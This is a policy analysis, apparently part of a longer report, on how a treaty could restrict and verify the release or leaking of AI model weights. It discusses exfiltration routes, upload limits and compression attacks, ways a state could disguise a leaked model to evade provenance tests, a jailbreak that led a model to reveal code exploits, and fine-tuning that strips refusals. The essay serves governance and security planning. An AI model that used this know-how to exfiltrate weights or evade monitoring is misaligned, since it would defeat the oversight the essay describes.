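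In January 2025 a Biden administration rule added model weights to the US export control list for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and officials would normally have refused one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Its security guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), explicitly did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

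A company that expected to be refused a licence could therefore have avoided needing one by publishing its model. Few companies would give away a frontier model just to avoid a licence, so the gap may have seemed harmless. The same gap would be a serious flaw in a treaty meant to restrain developers who routinely publish their models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this also removed the control category for weights. The new rule concentrates on hardware. For example, it restricts foreign data centres from giving Chinese companies remote access to more computing capacity than roughly 760 H100s provide.

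### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The law firm Steptoe traces the order to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made the model point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

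Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter, which Commerce's AI laboratory had tested.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied it to all foreigners. A customer who sends a question to Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules and had said that potential access to technology did not count as releasing it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

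Commerce would have had a better case if Anthropic had been sending the weights themselves to a foreign company, because that probably counts as releasing technology. If Anthropic had already published them, the government would have lost most of its practical power, because Anthropic could not have switched off other people's copies. The exclusion for published technology would also have given Anthropic a legal defence.

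The government could shut down a hosted model with one letter, on weak legal grounds, but it has no comparable way to withdraw a model whose weights have been published. A treaty would therefore need laws that apply before publication. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The legal website Just Security is more sceptical. It expects such controls to be porous, and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks.

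### Are weights speech?

A company denied permission to publish could argue that the government was censoring it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* sets out the basic argument that weights resemble computer code, which courts have treated as speech, so a ban on distributing weights is censorship. Its contributors disagreed about the California safety bill that prompted this argument but agreed that the argument was quite weak.

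The most important precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules then required permission to share it, and the State Department refused it for both the source code and his paper, according to another Lawfare article. A district court ruled in 1996 that both were speech. An appeals court sided with Bernstein in 1999 but did not extend speech protection to object code, the version of a program that machines run and people can't easily read. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and other courts are free to disagree.

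In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what encryption code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. That reasoning would help a government restrict a dangerous model even if weights were speech.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine rather than a reader. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and debate. Scher is the lead author of the MIRI draft, so he has an interest in finding restrictions lawful, but he and Mark still advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection.

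Advocates of open models put more emphasis on free speech. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), addressed to the US government, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) takes the milder position that officials may have to tailor their measures to satisfy the First Amendment.

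The think tank TechFreedom argues that AI outputs are information that the public has a constitutional right to receive. An advocate could extend this argument to weights, because someone who runs their own copy of a model can get answers that a company's service would refuse to give. But a treaty that restricted downloads could leave the same model available as a service, so the public could still receive most of its lawful outputs.

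The comparison between weights and object code seems persuasive when people download a file only to run it. It is less persuasive when applied to researchers, who study weights to learn how models work and publish altered versions for others to examine. A court could protect that exchange and still let the government restrict a model with dangerous abilities.

### How much danger must a government prove?

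If weights do count as speech, the outcome depends on the kind of restriction. Courts are most hostile to a direct government ban on publication, known as a classic prior restraint. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher draw from the case, such a ban requires harm that is "direct, immediate, and irreparable".

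In 1979, a judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that some information is destructive enough to endanger life and free speech. A newspaper then published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. No higher court ruled on whether the judge was right.

The case offers a treaty some support because it shows that an American court may stop publication to prevent a catastrophe. But the judge knew what hydrogen bombs could do, and a government trying to stop the release of a model because it might help someone build superintelligence would have much less direct evidence. The case also shows how quickly a court order becomes useless when someone else has the same material.

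Licensing schemes face a different test, which depends on whether the government is objecting to what the speech contains. The table applies Mark and Scher's analysis to measures that a compute treaty might require, assuming that the First Amendment protects the material:

| Restriction | What the government would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| Ban on publishing AI research | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
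| Ban on releasing models that give dangerous answers | A compelling interest and a narrowly targeted rule |
| Ban on releasing models trained above a compute threshold | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it |

A compute threshold is probably easier to defend legally because it applies regardless of what a model outputs. A test of whether a model can give instructions for making a pathogen looks more like a rule about content. However, capability tests measure the danger better.

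The government could still win under the stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proving that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would apply better to models that help people make biological weapons than to more speculative fears of losing control of AI. Models that have already produced working cyberattacks should also give the government concrete evidence to show a judge.

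The MIRI draft's ban on publishing certain research looks the most vulnerable to legal challenge. If American courts struck it down but upheld the limits on releasing weights, algorithmic progress would continue and the parties would have to keep lowering any release threshold based on compute.

### A licensing system that could survive in court

Courts generally demand four safeguards when a government requires permission to speak: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. Mark and Scher note that a scheme regulating only the time, place and manner of speech may not need them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That is sensible, because if a court suspended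 the system, Congress could hardly add the protections in time.

An international review would have trouble meeting these standards. Inspectors could keep their test questions secret, but they would have to explain what counted as failure. The existing US review of frontier models would be a poor template because the White House has no plans to publish the framework (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

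Deadlines cause a sharper conflict. To be safe, a treaty would keep a model private if the reviewers ran out of time, but an American judge would be reluctant to let officials block speech indefinitely by failing to decide. Congress could require the government to go to court before a short deadline expired and could keep the ban in place until the judge ruled.

A judge would also want evidence that justified blocking a release. If China tested an American model with sealed questions and disclosed only a failing score, the US government could not easily defend a refusal to allow the model's release. An American court has no practical way to make Chinese inspectors change their decision. Congress would probably have to give the final decision to an American agency, because a judge could order that agency to permit a release that the treaty body had refused.

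Mark and Scher conclude that Congress must give an agency explicit authority, because courts are suspicious when agencies claim sweeping new powers under old laws. They also warn that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The Commerce Department might be able to restrict the publication of weights by adding an exception to its export rules, as it did for gun files, but a new statute would be much safer.

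### China and the European Union

China's government has fewer legal obstacles. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and services as well as goods, and one of its stated purposes is to meet international non-proliferation obligations. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, officials can impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items. The law applies when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to foreigners, which should cover posting weights on a foreign website.

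China's 2023 rules on generative AI are less useful, since they govern services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers who don't offer such services. However, the government could amend the rules, and Chinese courts can't strike down national legislation for violating the constitution's promise of free speech, so a developer would have little legal protection against an order not to publish weights. China may not want to give such orders, though, because it has policy reasons to encourage open models.

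The European Union falls between the two. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require approval before publication, and the EU's export rules exempt technology and software in the public domain, much as American rules do.

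The EU would probably need new legislation to enforce a release ban. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate, so a narrow ban on dangerous releases could be lawful. Speed is a bigger problem, since the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

### Would compliance be lopsided?

Limits on publishing weights would probably restrict Chinese developers more than American ones at first. An American company could persuade a judge to suspend the rules and publish a model before the government won its appeal, while Chinese developers remained bound. The judge's order would not excuse the United States under international law, because a state generally can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. China might reasonably stop complying in response.

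The imbalance may be smaller in practice than in law. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, while the American companies with the strongest models mostly keep them closed for commercial reasons. So a temporary gap in American law might lead to few important releases, although one would be enough to do lasting damage.

China's greater legal power also makes its compliance harder for outsiders to judge. Its government could quietly let a favoured company share weights with a state laboratory, and Chinese courts and rival companies would be unlikely to expose it. Unlike a public release, a private transfer would not be obvious in either country.

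The parties could reduce the imbalance by delaying the treaty's entry into force until each had passed the necessary laws. The United States could also allow developers to train a model only if they agree to keep its weights secret, since training looks more like conduct than speech. Courts might still treat that condition as a restriction on publishing. For legacy models, the treaty would depend on an American statute that nobody has tested in court.

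## How could the parties verify that no one releases or leaks restricted weights?

The parties would have to keep track of the files containing restricted weights, because monitoring chips won't reveal that someone has copied a finished model. Their chances of proving a violation would depend heavily on how the weights got out.

### Four ways for weights to get out

| Violation | What other parties would see | What they would have to prove |
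|---|---|---|
| Open publication by the developer | The files and an announcement | That the treaty restricted the model |
| Anonymous publication | The files | Which model they came from and who released them |
| A leak that the government blames on thieves | The files, or a report of a theft | That the government arranged the leak or neglected security |
| Private transfer to an ally | Possibly nothing | That the transfer happened |

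If a developer publishes restricted weights under its own name, the violation is public and the other parties can impose penalties at once. The threat of penalties would probably deter most companies, but penalties can't make the weights secret again.

A private transfer is the hardest to detect. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. An ally given the weights would have just as little reason to offer them to the public. It could use them in a weapons laboratory or a hacking unit, where no outsider would query the model.

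Leaks blamed on thieves are hard to judge because the explanation will sometimes be true. In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. According to AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information that hackers had taken from another company. The group could use the model but did not obtain its weights. If it had, a foreign government would have struggled to tell whether that member was careless, stealing or acting on instructions.

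### Keeping track of every copy

To prevent a release, the parties need to know which restricted models exist and who can copy them. The MIRI draft has thorough tracking rules for chips. Governments must list the location, type and quantity of the chips in every covered cluster, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. But under the draft, a company could move a restricted model to another country without telling anyone.

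A register of models could fill this gap by recording each restricted model's hash, the sites that hold it and the people who can access it. It would also have to include the checkpoints developers save throughout training, their backups and the smaller versions they make that need less compute to run. A checkpoint from the last day of training would be almost as useful to a foreign government as the final weights. The treaty body can already request checkpoints from runs it monitors, but it would need new powers to find out what copies of a legacy model exist.

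Companies have begun to guard their weights in ways a treaty could copy. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls that the company introduced when it launched Claude Opus 4, including a requirement that two people authorise access to weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's policy at the time, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" outside the scope of the security standard these controls were meant to meet.

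Insiders with authorised access are the main concern for a treaty. A government that wanted to leak a model could order both people whose keys are needed to access the weights to cooperate, then have someone alter the access log. To prevent this, inspectors from a rival country could hold one of the two keys and receive a copy of each log entry as the system creates it. Companies would dislike this because it would let a foreign government delay routine work.

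Inspectors would also have to check what people carry out of data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to hold a missile, but a drive holding a trillion-weight model fits in a pocket. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests a data centre with a single entrance and thick concrete walls, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. The parties could probably do this at a few sites holding the most capable models, but not at every data centre that runs a commercial model.

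Whistleblowers could reveal violations that the guards missed. The MIRI draft promises them asylum and voids any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. These protections cover all violations of the agreement, so they would apply to a release rule as soon as the parties added one. They would be less effective against leaks than against secret training, because training needs many technicians over a long period, while two or three people can copy a file in an afternoon.

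Challenge inspections, which a party can request when it suspects a site, would usually come too late. The host country has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but data can still leave by cable. Each inspection also needs the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory.

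### How slowly could data leave a facility?

Weights are much larger than most secrets, which gives the defenders an advantage. If a data centre can send out data only slowly, a thief who controls all its computers still needs a long time to remove the model over the network. Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each:

10^12 weights × 4 bits = 4 × 10^12 bits = 500 gigabytes

An ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second would transfer this file in about 67 minutes. To make the transfer take 30 days, inspectors would have to limit the connection to about 1.5 megabits per second.

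The table shows how such limits would affect a service that answers questions in text. It assumes 17 bits per token, the figure that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses for uncompressed output.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to send 500 GB | Total data per day | Answers of 500 tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 67 minutes | 10,800 GB | 10 billion |
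| 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 1,080 GB | 1 billion |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 108 GB | 100 million |
| 1.5 Mbit/s | 31 days | 16 GB | 15 million |

Fifteen million answers a day would be plenty for a research laboratory and perhaps for a small company, but a popular service would need much more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies running models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. Images and video would use up the allowance faster than text.

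The limit would also have to cover the combined traffic from all sites that hold the weights. If a company ran the model in 20 data centres, each with its own allowance of 1.5 megabits per second, someone who controlled all of them could copy the file out in a day and a half.

Compression could make the limit easier to meet. Language models can compress text to about a tenth of its original size without losing anything. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues got down to about a thirtieth by asking a model to rewrite its answer more briefly before compressing it. Compression alone would shrink 300 gigabytes of text a day to 30 gigabytes, and rewriting first would shrink it to 10, which is within the limit. Customers might not mind shorter answers to simple questions, but a programmer who asks for a long piece of code usually needs all of it.

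*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) and the later *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warn that attackers could compress the weights before stealing them, so inspectors would need a lower limit than this arithmetic suggests.

Inspectors could allow more traffic if they checked it for hidden data. A model's answers follow predictably from its weights, the question and a recorded source of randomness, so a separate trusted computer can test whether the model would have given a particular answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that such checks would make a hidden leak more than 200 times slower. The rival government would have to trust the checking computer, and the company would have to let that computer hold another copy of the weights.

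The strictest published plan for protecting weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). It aims to protect AI companies against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The weights would stay in an enclave inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection, and hardware would cap the data leaving the enclave. Any additional data would have to be carried out on an encrypted drive. The draft's main stated assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. That is reasonable for a model doing research inside a company, but not for one serving millions of customers. A treaty could therefore set a very low limit on outgoing data for models trained under an exemption for safety research, while closed legacy models in commercial use would need a higher limit and checks on their answers.

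Redwood Research's post gives about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply stop attackers who don't enter the building, and a 60 per cent chance that compressing and restricting uploads would be useful even without strong guarantees. These are one researcher's guesses, and they apply to thieves, not to a government that leaks its own country's model and controls the building, the guards and the cables. The post also suggests splitting the cable's signal between several independent monitoring systems, which would help against such a government because the United States and China could each build one. But an upload limit that makes copying the weights out take 30 days only helps if someone notices the leak in that time and has the authority to cut the cable.

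### What existing verification schemes could show

The detailed schemes for verifying AI treaties are designed for activities much larger than copying a file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, all meant to oversee thousands of chips working for months. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

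The technical layers would miss someone copying weights to a drive. Verifying where models and data are located on monitored hardware, which the authors list as an unsolved research problem, would come closer to detecting this. It might let the parties confirm which models a declared data centre was running, but it would not reveal a copy on an ordinary computer elsewhere. The remaining methods are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, whose effectiveness the authors call unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

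Scher and Thiergart set three verification goals: finding chips, confirming that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and confirming that test results come from the right model. The third would help a release review, because secure hardware could show that the tested weights matched the deployed ones. None of these goals concerns whether anyone has released a model. To monitor how people use AI, they suggest keeping weights inside a data centre and watching that data centre closely. This approach works only if the weights stay secret, so it can't be used to prove that they are secret.

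Chip monitoring could still expose some private transfers. The MIRI draft lets the treaty body require operators to declare what their chips are doing, and lets it rerun some of that work to check. If operators also had to declare the hash of every large model they used, inspectors might find an American model running in an allied country that had no permission to hold it. The ally could avoid detection by using a hidden cluster, or by altering the weights slightly so that the hash no longer matched.

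These schemes could give the parties reasonable confidence that declared copies were where they should be, but not that no other copies existed.

### Tracing a file to its source

When an unknown model appears online, inspectors would first compare its hash with those in the register. A match would identify the model, but changing even one weight would prevent a match. Without a match, inspectors would need a statistical test of whether the model is related to a registered one.

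Such tests work well on ordinary models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that an existing test, which compares models' answers, identified 146 of 160 models derived from a known original and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. If the treaty body compared a leaked file with 240 registered models, including the true source, it would have a 91 per cent chance of finding the source and about a 10 per cent chance of also accusing an innocent developer. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single error.

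*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for offering no guaranteed limit on false accusations. Its method produces a short list of possible sources. In an example with two true sources among 50 candidates, the list included the true sources 96 per cent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. A treaty body could use the list to decide whose logs to examine first.

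A different test uses the order in which a model was trained on its data. Developers shuffle the data randomly, and a model memorizes later examples slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspect model shows this pattern for the order used in a particular training run, it almost certainly comes from that run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows how to run this test with a provable limit on false matches. Inspectors could use the test for any new model that needed approval, since they would already have access to its training data, but the developer would also have to record the order. For legacy models, they would depend on whatever records the developer had kept.

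All this evidence becomes weaker if someone deliberately disguises the model. *Stemma* (2026), another test based on answers, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it, but a government hiding a violation would do so. Further training also gradually makes the traces of earlier training harder to detect. The 91 per cent detection rate comes from derived models whose makers had no particular reason to hide their origin, so inspectors should expect a lower rate against a state. If a test found no link between a file and a restricted model, that would not prove they were unrelated.

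If every authorised copy of a model carried a different hidden mark, the mark in a leaked file might show whether the file came from the developer, a cloud company or the treaty body itself. In one small precedent, an anonymous user posted a language model on Hugging Face in January 2024, and users noticed that it behaved like one from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked a watermarked version of an old model. The company had good reason to be frank about a model it no longer considered valuable, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would be less helpful.

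If inspectors could not identify the source, they might try to show that the model exceeded the compute cap. Since they can't tell from the weights file how many tokens the model was trained on, they would have to estimate its training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute they know. Kimi K2.5's near-tie with GPT-5 suggests that such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate could justify investigating a model that seemed far above the cap, but it could not prove a violation near the cap.

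### Could hosting sites block a release?

Most people download models from a few large websites. Hugging Face is American, and its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, belongs to Alibaba, so the two governments that would run the treaty could regulate both. They could require the sites to hold large new models for a few days before publishing them, check them against the treaty body's register, and keep records of who uploaded them.

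A hash check would take little compute and almost never produce a false match. Statistical tests would be harder to use at this scale. At the error rate in *Witness Overlap*, comparing the 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family with just one restricted model would produce about 70 false matches. The sites could reduce that number by testing only models above a certain size, and could have a human specialist examine each match before blocking anything.

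Checks by hosting sites would mainly stop careless developers and ordinary users, because a government determined to spread a model would not upload it there. Leaks can also bypass these sites. Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but in March 2023 someone leaked it through BitTorrent, a system that lets people exchange files directly, so no website could review it first. Alibaba would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking its own releases and those of its competitors. The checks are still worth using because the delay would be little burden and could catch honest mistakes.

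### What counts as proof, and who is responsible?

The MIRI draft doesn't specify how much evidence the Executive Council needs to find a violation. It lets any party take "protective actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A statistical match between two models would be a reckless basis for them. The parties would do better to require little evidence for demanding logs or an inspection and much more for sanctions.

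The International Court of Justice has dealt with a similar lack of direct evidence. In 1946 British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The court held Albania responsible in 1949 because nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. It accepted indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area and Britain could not easily investigate there, but it required that the inference leave no reasonable doubt.

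A government accused of leaking weights would be in much the same position as Albania, because it would control the building, the staff and most of the records. Joint monitoring could narrow down how the leak happened. If the meters on the cables showed no unusual traffic, the file probably left on a drive. If the log showed that nobody had opened the weights, either someone had altered the log or the leak came from another copy. Such evidence might show where the leak happened but not who ordered it.

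Under general international law, a state is responsible for the actions of its officials and of people acting on its instructions. It is not automatically responsible for a thief or a disloyal employee, though it can be at fault for failing to take the care it owed. A treaty could make that duty much clearer by listing the controls each government must ensure at every site with restricted weights. An inspector could then report a missing log or a disconnected meter as a violation before anything leaked. After a leak, the government responsible for the site would have to show that the controls had been working.

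Shifting the burden of proof this way is fair because the government holds the evidence, but it might encourage a government to conceal a genuine theft. Other parties would then lose time they could have spent preparing for the model's spread. The treaty could impose much lighter penalties on governments that reported a loss within a day or two. It would also need a rule for leaks from the treaty body's own copies, since no single government would be responsible for those.

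The Council could respond to a serious violation by demanding more monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware or sanctions, but it could do none of this to the United States or China without that country's consent. If one of them leaked a model, the other's strongest response would be to leave the treaty and resume training.

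## What could a treaty do about weights that are already public?

Guards and upload limits can protect only weights that are still secret. If a treaty were signed tomorrow, many capable models would already be available for anyone to download, and no government could recall them. Scher and colleagues accept this. In their draft, they let people keep running these models but try to stop anyone from improving them much.

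### How large is the stock?

Scher and colleagues' count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 includes both open and closed models. The public table *synthetic pretraining tracker* allows a rough count of the open ones. It lists 39 prominent open-weight models released up to 13 February 2026, with enough detail on 34 of them to estimate training compute at six FLOP per active weight per token. By that estimate, 21 of the 34 are above 10^24 FLOP.

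The true number in December 2026 must be higher, because the table leaves out gpt-oss-120B and developers have since published Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and several other large models.

Fewer models with public weights would exceed a higher cap. Epoch AI lists 33 models, known by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and at least two of them, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, are open-weight. None of the 33 has an estimate above 10^27 FLOP, the cap that Miotti and Aguirre propose. A treaty with that cap would leave almost no existing open-weight models to address, but only because it would allow anyone to train comparable ones.

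People have also made many copies. *The ATOM Report* (2026) follows about 1,500 open language models and counts more than three billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Many are presumably repeat downloads by automated systems, but a government needs only one copy to use a model.

### Is the limit on post-training low enough?

Inspectors could enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of a legacy model in declared data centres. They would find it harder on the 16 H100s that anyone may own without declaring them. On the draft's assumptions, these perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second:

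10^23 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 million seconds ≈ 73 days

The same chips would need two years to train a new model up to the cap, ten times the 73 days they would need to reach the post-training limit, so the post-training limit is easier to break in secret. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible stricter limit on undeclared clusters, but that would only lengthen the 73 days to 146. To lengthen it to two years, the parties would have to inspect every set of more than about 1.6 H100s, including those at many university departments and small companies.

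Memory makes cheating harder than this arithmetic suggests. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips store both each weight and the corrections to it. Sixteen H100s could fully retrain a model of up to about 80 billion weights. To train a trillion-weight model on those chips, a cheater would have to leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones, or keep moving data on and off the chips, which is slow.

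Companies now spend far more than 10^23 FLOP on improving public models. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. The American company Cursor then used Kimi K2.5 as the base for its coding model Composer 2. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes two stages, further pre-training on text rich in code and then large-scale reinforcement learning. About a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base, a Cursor vice president said, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's own share rose to 85 per cent, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Combining these shares with Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 gives a rough idea of the scale:

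| New model | Public model it started from | Further training (FLOP) | Multiple of the draft's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 29 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 170 |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | About 330 |

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks, compared with 47.9 for Cursor's previous model. This doesn't show how much the extra training added to Kimi K2.5, because the comparison is with Cursor's own earlier model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an index of coding agents. The draft would have forbidden all three projects, so its limit is low enough to stop improvement on this commercial scale.

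A limit of 10^23 FLOP would still let a developer train Kimi K2.5 on another 520 billion tokens, about 1,700 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their hostile fine-tuning. That is more than enough to remove a model's refusals or specialise it in a dangerous subject. A lower limit would constrain honest companies in declared data centres, but it would be hard to enforce on undeclared hardware, since 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week.

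Fewer people now have the skills to do this well than have the chips, but AI is removing that obstacle too. PostTrainBench measures how well AI agents can improve an open-weight model on their own. In August, Import AI (2026) reported that a system from the startup Intology had scored 44.7 per cent, higher than any other agent tested, and that it had beaten the human baseline when given much more compute. A small group with an undeclared cluster may soon need little expertise of its own.

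The draft also has two gaps in how it counts training compute. It limits each post-training run but doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. If they don't, a developer could put a model through ten runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each. The parties could close this gap by counting all training done on a model and its descendants since the treaty began. The other gap concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training then reinforces the successful ones. The definition of a training run seems to include the attempts, but a developer could argue that generating them is inference. Since the attempts can take much of the computation, the treaty should explicitly count them.

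Even a perfect limit on training would leave some ways to get more from a public model. The draft exempts methods that don't change the weights, such as better prompts. Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, adds in *The Closing Window* that people can make models more capable by running them for longer on each problem. Barnett thinks a treaty might therefore have to monitor inference, though large-scale inference may be practical only on clusters that inspectors already watch.

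### Can an undeclared cluster run a large public model?

A trillion-weight model stored at four bits per weight would take up 500 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. The owner could use the remaining 780 gigabytes for the working data of the conversations the model was handling, or load a second copy and have 280 gigabytes left. One copy would fit on a standard server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory.

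MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026 to stop cheats from training a model across many small undeclared sites, not to stop people from running models whose weights are already public. Its simulations suggest that the limit nearly doubles the cost of such a network and makes it need five times as many sites. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for the limit at four bits per weight, but at three bits it would need only about 1,125 gigabytes, so someone willing to lose some quality could probably run it within the limit.

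To keep trillion-weight models off undeclared chips, the parties would have to lower the memory limit below 500 gigabytes, which is the memory of about six H100s. That would bring ordinary eight-chip servers under inspection and still miss many useful models. Qwen3-32B, for example, took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, seven times the cap. At four bits per weight, it needs 16 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming graphics card.

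Most individuals still can't run the largest models. The newsletter Understanding AI described Kimi K2 Thinking as arguably the best open model in the world at the time of its review, though difficult to run locally. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips matched the frontier within a year. A low cap would slow this progress considerably, because developers have been using more than 10^24 FLOP to train even small models.

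### What else could slow people down?

Barnett judges that if someone publishes a dangerous model small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, preventing its use could become "effectively impossible". Authorities would have a better chance if the developer had shared the weights with only a limited group, but they would still struggle to verify that no member had passed them on.

The remaining measures can only make a public model harder to obtain or less useful, and they work much better against individuals than against states:

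| Measure | Effect on an individual | Effect on a state |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-model lists in monitored data centres | Stops use on rented chips, but not at home | Keeps the model off declared chips, but not hidden ones |
| Removal from hosting sites | Delays casual users | Almost none |
| Better defences | Blocks many attacks | Blocks some attacks, but not use for AI research |

#### Approved models in monitored data centres

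Under an approved-model list, the operator of a declared data centre could run only models that the treaty body had accepted. Inspectors could check this by rerunning some of the operator's work, which would be unusually easy with public weights because they could download the same file. An operator would gain nothing by slightly altering a banned model, because the altered version wouldn't be on the list either.

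A list of approved models would burden honest users, who run many thousands of modified models. The treaty body could approve an original model together with small changes to it, but a small change is enough to remove a model's refusals. A sensible compromise would let data centres run any legacy model until testers found a dangerous one, then require approval for models of similar ability.

The list would limit the scale at which a state could use a banned model. A government with most of its chips in declared data centres couldn't openly run the model across its economy or armed forces, but it could run it in a hidden laboratory. To prevent that, inspectors would have to track every cluster able to run the model, which for a small model includes home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally wrong to try.

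#### Removal from hosting sites

Deleting a model from the large hosting sites would delay casual users and would probably lead companies to stop using it, because they would not want to depend on an illegal copy. It might delay a determined individual by a few days.

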